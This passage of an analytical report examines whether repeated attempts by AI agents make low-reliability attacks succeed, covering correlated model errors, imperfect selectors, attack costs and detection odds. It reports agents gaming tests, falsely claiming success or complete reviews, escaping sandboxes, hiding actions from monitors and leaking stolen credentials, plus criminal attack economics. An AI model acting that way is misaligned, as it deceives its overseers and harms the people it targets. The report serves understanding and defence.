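Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

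*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The remaining similarity rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the rise. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues are not fully independent, because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also relied on multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option.

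For retries, whether one model succeeds where another fails matters more than whether both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this by simulating a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if 20 firms chose independently. For those applicants, 20 attempts with various models all failed. Some of them may have been badly suited to the job, just as some targets are hard for every attacker.

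Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This test was stricter, because the second model had to produce the same wrong answer every time and had no list of options to choose from. The figure also covers just one pair of models. The studies suggest that a second model will succeed on some questions that the first consistently gets wrong, but that the two models' failures will not be independent.

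### Ways to restore variety

The Beta example shows how much using different models could help an attacker. A thousand attempts with one model give a 37% chance of success. If the attacker splits them between two models whose success rates on the target are unrelated, the chance rises to 55%. With ten such models and 100 attempts each, it is 91%. Real models resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller.

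Operators who have only one model can raise its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. This makes rare moves more common, but because it affects every token, it also makes random mistakes more likely over a long task. A higher temperature also cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2024), which found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the temperature or the prompts did not fix this.

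Changing the prompt can still help when the prompt is the shared cause of failure. A new description of the target or a suggestion to try another route can remove an obstacle that stopped every earlier attempt. Jailbreaking relies on the same kind of variation.

Notes on past failures can also push an agent to try something new, which is useful because agents often repeat the same wrong answer, as McFadyen and colleagues found. But if a good method fails once through bad luck and the agent writes that it doesn't work, later attempts may abandon it. An operator who gives every copy the same note also creates a new common cause of failure.

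*Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this by having language models read logs in which tools had failed by chance, write lessons from them, and then choose a tool. The chance failures affected the models' choices. On the study's measure, where zero means no effect, the result was 0.18 when the log did not describe the failures as independent one-off events and 0.04 when it did. The two figures come from different simulated situations, so the description may not be what caused the difference.

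### Whether reinforcement learning narrows coverage

Training itself may reduce variety. Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and behaviour that led to correct answers is made more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

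They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) than for its trained version. In another experiment, the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt rose from 26% to 43% during training, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

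To check whether the original models had guessed correctly by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. On one set of mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems.

After training, the model solved more problems on nearly every attempt, but there were also more problems that it never solved in the samples. In the 1% example, training moves a model partway towards the case in which all attempts succeed or fail together. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original's improved coverage only slightly, so the loss of randomness explains only part of the change.

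*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument that training on human preferences cannot produce a correct line of reasoning to which the original model gives zero probability. But language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. Training that raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten makes a new ability available in practice, whether or not it existed in principle before.

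*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues. The researchers identified problems at the edge of what a model could solve, gave it guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised both the share of problems that Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models solved at the first attempt and the share they solved in 256 attempts. The result shows that training that includes reinforcement learning need not narrow coverage. It is only a limited challenge to Yue and colleagues, because they had also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger one. The disagreement is now mostly about what reinforcement learning can do without such help.

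Neither side has settled the matter for long agent tasks. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models on problems with a single answer, and they suggest that agents that interact with their surroundings over many turns might learn new strategies. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models had more tasks within reach than older ones, so any narrowing within one round of training has not stopped coverage from growing between generations. An attacker with access to a model's original weights could try the original model for its wider coverage, but Yue and colleagues found that such models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses, which would be a serious handicap in a task with many steps.

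## Who picks out the rare success

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports on how to break into a company's network, and one of them describes a method that works. A criminal who cannot tell that report from the other 99 has a 1% chance of choosing it, no better than if the agent had written a single report. The extra attempts help him only if someone or something can pick out the report that works.

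### The share of accepted results that are good

A selector can reject a good result or accept a bad one. Suppose the agent's success rate is p, and the selector accepts a share t of good results and a share f of bad ones. An attempt is then both good and accepted with probability tp, and both bad and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted results that are good is therefore

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

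Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and a selector accepts 90% of good results and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are good, and the selector accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted results, about 15%, are good. The selector judges about 95% of all results correctly, but most of what it accepts is bad because bad results outnumber good ones by 99 to 1.

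More attempts do not raise this share. They only make the selector more likely to accept something, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves. In the example, an operator who acts on one randomly chosen accepted result succeeds 7% of the time after ten attempts, 15.3% after 100 and 15.4% after a million.

The remedy is to accept fewer bad results. The selector in the example could accept only 0.9% of bad results if half of the accepted results were to be good, and only 0.1% if 90% were to be good. If the success rate were one in a million and the selector accepted 5% of bad results, about one in 56,000 accepted results would be good.

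Even a weak selector saves work for an operator who can test the accepted results more thoroughly. To find a good one, he would have to test an average of six or seven accepted results instead of 100 unsorted ones. A second selector with the same error rates would raise the share of good results from 15% to 77% if its errors were independent of the first one's.

Selectors often make the same mistakes as one another. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one made almost no difference on MATH-500, but it raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

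### Tests and formal proofs

The best selector is an exact automatic check. For example, a proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language and rejects any wrong proof. Someone with a proof checker can let an agent fail a million times without reading the failures. But *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most kinds of work have no perfect check.

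Software tests are less exact because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. In one exercise, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained no decimals. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues checked 122 programming problems and found that the tests for 35 of them failed solutions the dataset listed as correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of software problems, are broken.

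An agent may also cheat the test. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) lists attacks that worked on early versions of its own tests. In one, a background process overwrote the file that held the score. In another, a program that was supposed to run faster stored its earlier answers and returned them when the test repeated an input. This made it look 194 times faster, while the reference solution was 38 times faster.

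In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how much repeated attempts help when the tests used to check them are imperfect. They had weak and strong models write many solutions to simple programming exercises, then ran the solutions that passed the ordinary tests through a much fuller set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. For some models, a solution that passed the ordinary tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models match GPT-4o's accuracy.

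They also scored the models with a penalty for mistakes. A correct solution earned one point, and a wrong one that passed the tests lost up to eight. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Models solve the easy exercises in their first few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where solutions that pass the tests are more often wrong.

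This is a strong argument against using a weak model and many attempts to write a company's software. It is less decisive for crime, where the penalty for a false lead may be different. A criminal who tries one may lose only a few minutes, although he may also set off an alarm. If false leads carry no penalty, extra attempts eventually stop helping but never worsen the outcome. Stroebl and colleagues note that their result comes largely from exercises with poor tests and that results may differ for other kinds of task.

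Iyengar supports the main result and proves a limit on how much an imperfect selector can reduce the chance of success. Compared with a selector that never accepts a bad result, the reduction is at most the number of attempts multiplied by f, the share of bad results the selector accepts. If a selector accepts one bad result in 1,000, its false acceptances lower the chance of success over 20 attempts by at most two percentage points. False acceptances matter mainly when there are enough attempts for them to add up.

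He also found that tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's mistakes. On one set of programming exercises, 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing answers that were wrong, so the two findings are compatible. For example, if the weak model is right 5% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accept every correct answer, then about 22% of the weak model's passing answers are wrong but only 3% of GPT-4o's.

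The difference matters for tasks that even a strong model rarely completes. If the same acceptance rates held on a task that each model got right 1% of the time, about 40% of the weak model's accepted answers would be correct, compared with only 3% of GPT-4o's. A better model may succeed more often but produce failures that are harder to spot.

### Voting and scoring

Where no exact check exists, operators can take the most common answer or the one scored highest by a reward model, an AI model trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues tried both methods on mathematics problems, along with a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama 3 8B Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods picked a correct answer rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues write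 in one passage that the gains from these methods level off at about 100 attempts, and in another that they level off at several hundred.

Voting cannot pick out a rare success, because an answer that appears once in 100 attempts loses to any wrong answer that appears twice. Reward models do not depend on how often an answer appears, and they could detect sound reasoning behind a correct answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and found over 90% of it sound, even on problems that the model usually got wrong.

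Combining scores from several evaluators can help pick out correct answers, but not on every benchmark. Iyengar reports that a score combined from several AI judges and reward models picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges alone. On GPQA, the combined score did worse than a single judge.

### A human expert

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan reports running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on code from the part of Linux that shares files over a network, to see whether it would find a security flaw he had already found himself. It found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was none. Another 28 reports described flaws that did not exist. Heelan does not explain why these figures add up to 102. About 22% of the reports that claimed a flaw were right.

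Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code instead of 3,300 and ran it another 100 times. The model found the known flaw only once, but while reading the other results, Heelan found a report of a similar, real flaw he hadn't known about. Simon Willison, a programmer whose software Heelan used for the runs, says the new flaw turned up in one run out of 100. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

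This case is the most favourable one for the argument that many attempts can make up for unreliability. The model nearly always failed, but its failures did no harm, and one person turned a single success into a discovery. If each false report took 20 minutes to dismiss, 50 of them would take about 17 hours, which is little time to spend finding a serious flaw in widely used software.

But the experiment needed Heelan's expertise. He could recognise the known flaw because he had found it before, and the new one because he knew the code well. Even so, he nearly missed a correct finding in some of o3's reports, that the obvious repair for the first flaw, which he had proposed himself, was not enough. He noticed it only when he went back through the results, and he doubted that he would otherwise have read every report carefully enough to see it. A criminal with less knowledge would have to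 hire an expert or find another way to pick out the correct reports.

### The agent as its own judge

An agent working alone may have to decide for itself whether it has succeeded. The Princeton researchers found that agents' confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had got right, and other studies from 2026 mostly agree.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models repair software in 100 tasks. A second instance of the same model then examined each repair and estimated the chance it was correct.

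| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates hardly separated good repairs from bad ones. This is a larger problem than overconfidence, which an operator could correct by subtracting the usual excess. Given one good and one bad repair, the models rated the good one higher between 51% and 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When the researchers told the reviewing instance to look for bugs, the figure for Opus 4.5 rose from 55% to 64%, although with 100 tasks this could be chance.

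Some agents respond to failure by claiming success. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line and found that they fabricated success in 26% of failed runs. The fabrication began when the agent could no longer recover. Other AI models may not catch these false claims. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), AI judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is complete, but agents also write such messages after failing.

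Newer models still often report success after failing. The agents that Zeng and colleagues tested in late 2026 reported finishing with no shortcomings after 73% of the steps they had passed and 52% of the steps they had failed. If these rates held for a task with a 1% success rate, an agent's own report would be almost useless for picking out the successes.

| Selector | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted | Share of accepted results that are good |
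|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The selector in the first example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| One AI judge on MATH-500 (Iyengar) | 93% | 51% | 1.8% |
| Agents' own reports (Zeng and colleagues) | 73% | 52% | 1.4% |

Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed a clean finish after 26% of failed steps, and Grok 4.7 after 82%. But on a task with a 1% success rate, fewer than 4% of Opus 5.5's claims would be true even if it made one after every success.

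Agents may have better information about whether they succeeded than they report. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activity of three small open models and outperformed methods that use only the models' outputs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, also improved on existing methods by applying a simple separate model to the record of the whole run. Both methods need someone to train an extra predictor, so they would help an operator who has labelled examples of success and failure more than an agent acting alone.

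### The world's response

Sometimes the response to an attempt shows whether it worked. A password opens an account or fails, and a reply to a fraudulent message identifies a likely victim. An agent needs no judgement to learn from such responses, so its own assessment of its work hardly matters. Many steps of a computer break-in give this kind of feedback, which may be why agents do better at them than their self-assessments would suggest.

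A system's response can also mislead an agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers forged a message saying the request had succeeded, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order. Defenders can mislead agents in the same way, using decoy systems that appear to let an intruder in.

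An agent can also misjudge what counts as success. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into a program and bring back a secret piece of text. Within hours, some had worked out how to generate the text for any task without breaking in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. They therefore dismissed answers that might have passed and looked for ways to deceive the check they imagined.

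### A human operator and an agent alone

Suppose a criminal has an agent search a copy of some software for flaws 100 times on his own computer. With the 1% success rate and the selector from the first example, he gets about six reports to examine, and there is a 60% chance at least one is right. If he can test each one on the copy, he can throw away the bad reports before his victim sees anything, then act once on a result he knows to be good.

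If an agent acted on the first result that the same selector accepted, it would be right only 15% of the time. If it relied on its own judgement, at the rates in the table, it would be right about 1.4% of the time. Its mistakes would also happen on the victim's computers rather than on a private copy.

The agent also has to judge its progress during an attempt to decide whether to continue, start again or stop. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ability this requires as estimating, at each step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for such estimates, the average for Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. An agent that gave up when its confidence fell would have abandoned many attempts that went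 on to succeed.

The criminal's advantage over the lone agent depends on the task. An agent with enough computing power could also copy the software and test its reports in private. When a program's output or a real-world result shows exactly whether an attempt worked, the agent can use it as well as a person can. The human advantage is greatest in work that needs judgement, such as deciding whether an employee believes a false story or whether a stolen document is worth anything.

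### When there is too much to read

A human selector can also have too much output to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They could not read all this, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search it and summarise what mattered. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

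The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues tried to check it, but short extracts were hard to understand without much of the surrounding record, and the researchers often had to trust the agents. The agents made errors and poor judgements that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they expect others remain. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

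The case shows that judging results takes people a lot of work when the results are long and hard to check. But the investigators had a harder job than most criminals would. They needed an accurate account of the whole incident, so every error they missed made the account less accurate. A thief searching the same records for one working password could miss most of their contents and still succeed, and he could check the password by trying it.

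### Harms that need no selector

Some acts, such as deleting a database or sending a confidential file to the wrong person, do their damage at once and need no selector. Agents' poor judgement of their own work makes these cases worse, because a user who relies on the agent's report is acting as the selector, and a false report hides the failure from her. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, including a security audit and a check on whether a payments service was ready for release. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed that it had opened them all or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened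 every file.

A missed defect or a leaked password may do no harm until someone else finds it, which makes that person the selector. The selector may also be another agent. During the July 2026 incident, one of OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents to use.

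## What a failed attempt costs

The formula for repeated attempts leaves out the consequences of failure, which are sometimes small. When a criminal has an agent search a private copy of a program for flaws, a failed attempt wastes only computing and time. But if the agent tries to break into a live network, a few wrong passwords may lock the account he needs, and a strange login may alert security staff, who can then close the route it tried.

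A misaligned agent running inside a company has its computing paid for by the company, but it could lose far more than a criminal would if caught. If the developer catches one copy misbehaving, it can shut down or retrain every copy it controls. Losing a single session may not deter an agent, since some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own runs in July 2026, but losing every copy would end most plans.

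### When a paid attempt is worth making

If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in a gain G when it succeeds, it pays on average when

p × G > c

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and so costs c/p. At $10 per attempt, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time costs an average of $1,000 per success, and the attempts pay only if a success is worth more than that.

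The rule does not depend on the number of attempts. A hundred attempts at a hundred different targets cost a hundred times as much as one and bring in a hundred times as much on average, so running more copies cannot make attempts profitable if each one loses money on average. A larger budget does reduce the risk of running out of money before the first success. Someone who can afford only 50 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 61% chance of spending everything and getting nothing.

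When a failed attempt costs the attacker more than the computing it used, attempts must succeed more often or earn more to be profitable. Suppose a success is worth $10,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so each $10 attempt returns $100 on average. If one failure in ten also costs the attacker $2,000, perhaps in accounts or equipment he has to replace, this adds an average of $198 to the cost of each attempt, so he can expect to lose money.

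The attacker also has to know when to give up. In the earlier Beta example, each failure made it more likely that the target was one of the hard ones. With a $10,000 prize and a cost of $10 per attempt, the expected return on the next attempt falls to $10 after 90 failures, and the attacker should stop. His chance of succeeding within those 90 attempts is only 21%. If he knew that the success rate on this target was 1%, he should keep trying until he succeeded.

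The rule is less useful for attackers who don't want money. Nobody can say what a blackout is worth to a group that wants to cause one, and such a group may accept a higher cost per success than any thief would.

### What successes have cost

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested the rule in practice in October 2025, in a project run by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. They had agents look for ways to steal from simulated copies of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run. Two runs succeeded, and together they would have yielded $3,694 from the real contracts.

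That is one success in about 1,400 runs. At those prices, the agent needed one in about 1,500 to break even, so it made a profit of $218. Two successes are too few to show that such a search would usually be profitable. Without the larger theft, worth about $2,500, the agent would have lost roughly $2,300, and these figures exclude the builders' wages. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per success to fall, partly because an attacker could skip unpromising contracts and newer models need fewer tokens for a successful attack. An attacker who delays may also lose the money to someone else. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

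Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports costs. About 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this flaw, because the runs also produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. Anthropic told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so these runs were closer to single attempts at many targets than to repeated attempts at one.

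The fullest account of what failed attempts cost comes from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered difficult and important. Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that a proof checker would accept. A failed attempt therefore used up money and time but had no other consequences.

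GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, about 40 times the average cost of a successful attempt. The true cost per solution is a little higher, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the researchers used those of an older model. The attempts that hit the limit had actually spent between $545 and $572 each, and at those amounts the run cost about $37,000. Astra also solved a third problem, which the researchers left out of the score because the solution cost $405. With that solution included, the cost was about $12,000 per solution.

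Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought the researchers' total to five solved problems for over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each. Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the tests, lists every success in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
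| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 altogether, so around 98% of the money went on failures. Astra had already solved problems 74, 126 and 1 in the first run. The further attempts cost about $180,000 and added only problems 548 and 571, at roughly $90,000 each. They solved none of the 56 problems in the last row. Epoch AI varied the set-up too much for these figures to be a clean measure of diminishing returns.

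By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so Astra's repeated failures did not mean that the problems were out of reach. Many of the 17 solutions came in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI successes get announced while failures do not, so outsiders know neither the success rate nor the full cost. For the Erdős problems, counting only the two successful attempts would have underestimated the cost of the solutions by a factor of 40.

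### The race between success and notice

Against a live target, exposure may stop an attacker long before he runs out of money. Suppose he makes one attempt after another, each with success rate p. Defenders notice each failure with probability d, and as soon as they notice one, the campaign is over. An attempt can then end in success, with probability p, or in a failure that defenders notice, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back where he started. Unnoticed failures only prolong the race, so the chance that success comes first is

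p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that keeps trying has about a 50% chance of succeeding before it is noticed when defenders notice one failure in 100, and about a 9% chance when they notice one in ten.

| Share of failures that defenders notice | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 1% | Success rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
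| 10% | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These figures are for an attacker with unlimited attempts, so more copies in reserve wouldn't improve them. If 1% of attempts succeed and defenders notice one failure in ten, the campaign lasts about nine attempts on average, and an attacker with a thousand copies would almost never use most of them. When both rates are low, doubling the success rate improves the attacker's odds about as much as halving the rate at which defenders notice failures.

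If the attacker instead makes 100 independent attempts at once and nobody can stop them in time, his chance of at least one success is 63%, however alert the defenders are. But if they notice one failure in ten, they are almost certain to notice at least one, so this approach suits crimes that are over as soon as they succeed. It is worse for a plan that has to stay hidden afterwards. If defenders notice only one failure in 100, simultaneous attempts have a 24% chance of producing a success without any noticed failure. Attempts made in sequence have a 50% chance, because the attacker stops at his first success.

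Both models leave a lot out. In the sequential model, detection ends the campaign at once, but in practice security staff may take days to read an alarm or may misunderstand it. An attacker shut out by one company can also move on to the next. If he doesn't care which of a thousand companies he robs, and they don't warn one another, he loses only one target with each alarm. Spam can be profitable for a similar reason, even though nearly everyone ignores it.

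The formula also omits factors that help the defenders. Failures leave traces that add up, so the twentieth may be easier to notice than the first. A success may also set off an alarm. And the success rate may differ from target to target. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time on one target in ten and never on the rest, for an average of 1%. If defenders notice one failure in 100, its chance of succeeding on a random target before being noticed is 9%, compared with 50% if its success rate were 1% on every target.

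The 63% figure for simultaneous attempts depends on the attempts being independent. With the success rates in the Beta example, it falls to 22%. The 63% figure also depends on the target allowing all 100 attempts, but automatic defences can react much faster than people. If an account locks after five wrong passwords and each guess has a 1% chance of being right, the attacker has about a 5% chance of getting in, however many copies he runs.

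### One success or every stage

Security specialists have argued for years about which side these odds favour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one path that works, while defenders have to block every path or choose which ones to protect less well. It thinks the odds favour attackers today but may come to favour defenders.

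The security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) argued the opposite in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. A defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to begin responding, and an intruder who takes over more machines leaves more signs. Bejtlich added that this depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which the security team often doesn't control.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, turned this into a method of defence in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain, a term from military targeting. The intruder must study the target, prepare a malicious file, deliver it, get it to run, secure lasting access and open a line of communication before he can steal data or do other damage. If the defenders block any one stage, the attempt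 fails.

The two sides describe different parts of the same process. An attacker must pass every stage within one attempt, but he needs only one attempt to succeed. If he has a 50% chance of passing each of the seven stages, a single attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time. If failures have no consequences, 100 independent attempts give him a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders notice his first failure and shut him out for good, his chance stays at 0.8%. Many stages therefore help the defender most when failing at one makes later attempts harder or impossible.

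Hutchins and colleagues claim that failures also teach defenders how to stop later attempts, and they cite a case from March 2009. Lockheed Martin's security team caught an email with a malicious attachment, sent to five people, and stopped a similar one the next day. Nearly three weeks later, a third email arrived with a new sender address and subject, and it exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. But the attacker had reused an internet address and some software from the earlier attempts, so the team was able to block the email.

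The case shows how two failed attempts can spoil a third that is technically much better. But it is only one case, chosen by the defenders, and their account could not include intrusions they never noticed. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, provided that defenders adapt faster than attackers do.

AI agents could shift that balance either way. Copies of one model share weaknesses and also tend to behave alike, so their attempts may resemble one another and be easier for defenders to link. But Hutchins and colleagues assume that attackers reuse tools because replacing them is expensive. AI systems make software cheaper to write, so attackers may replace their tools more often. We can't tell from a 2009 case which effect is larger.

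### Whether failures serve as warnings

Even small improvements in defence add up if every failure leads to one. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of success and each failure lowers the next attempt's chance by a fixed fraction.

| Reduction after each failure | Chance of ever succeeding, with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% |

If each failure reduces the next attempt's chance of success by only 1%, an endless series of attempts does no better than 100 attempts against a defence that never changes. The table assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. If the attacker learns faster than the defenders, the chance of success rises with each attempt.

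Improvement on this scale requires somebody to notice the failure, understand it and act on it. titotal's argument about warning shots depends on governments and companies doing so, and two training pauses at OpenAI in 2026 offer some evidence for this. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it), as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

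While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

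So the company did act on its warnings, and made some sacrifice to do so. But the second escape came only weeks after the first pause, which suggests that the earlier response was not enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in an outside review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

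OpenAI was also unusually well placed to learn from failure. It owned the machines, held records of its agents' actions and could stop the agents itself. The victim of an outside attack usually sees only the traces on its own network and cannot switch off the attacker's agents. Even with those advantages, OpenAI needed a long review of its agents' past activity, which began after the July break-in. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

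A repair may also take a long time to reach the people who need it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. Publishing a repair is also risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public notice of a flaw and the accompanying code change into a working attack, and they advise organisations to install security updates faster.

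## What spam and phishing show about attacks that mostly fail

Long before AI agents existed, criminals made money from attacks that almost always fail. Most people delete spam (unwanted bulk email) or never see it, yet spammers keep sending it. Researchers have measured this business closely enough to show how rarely spam can succeed and still make a profit, and what limits an attacker who can fail almost any number of times.

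### One sale in 12 million emails

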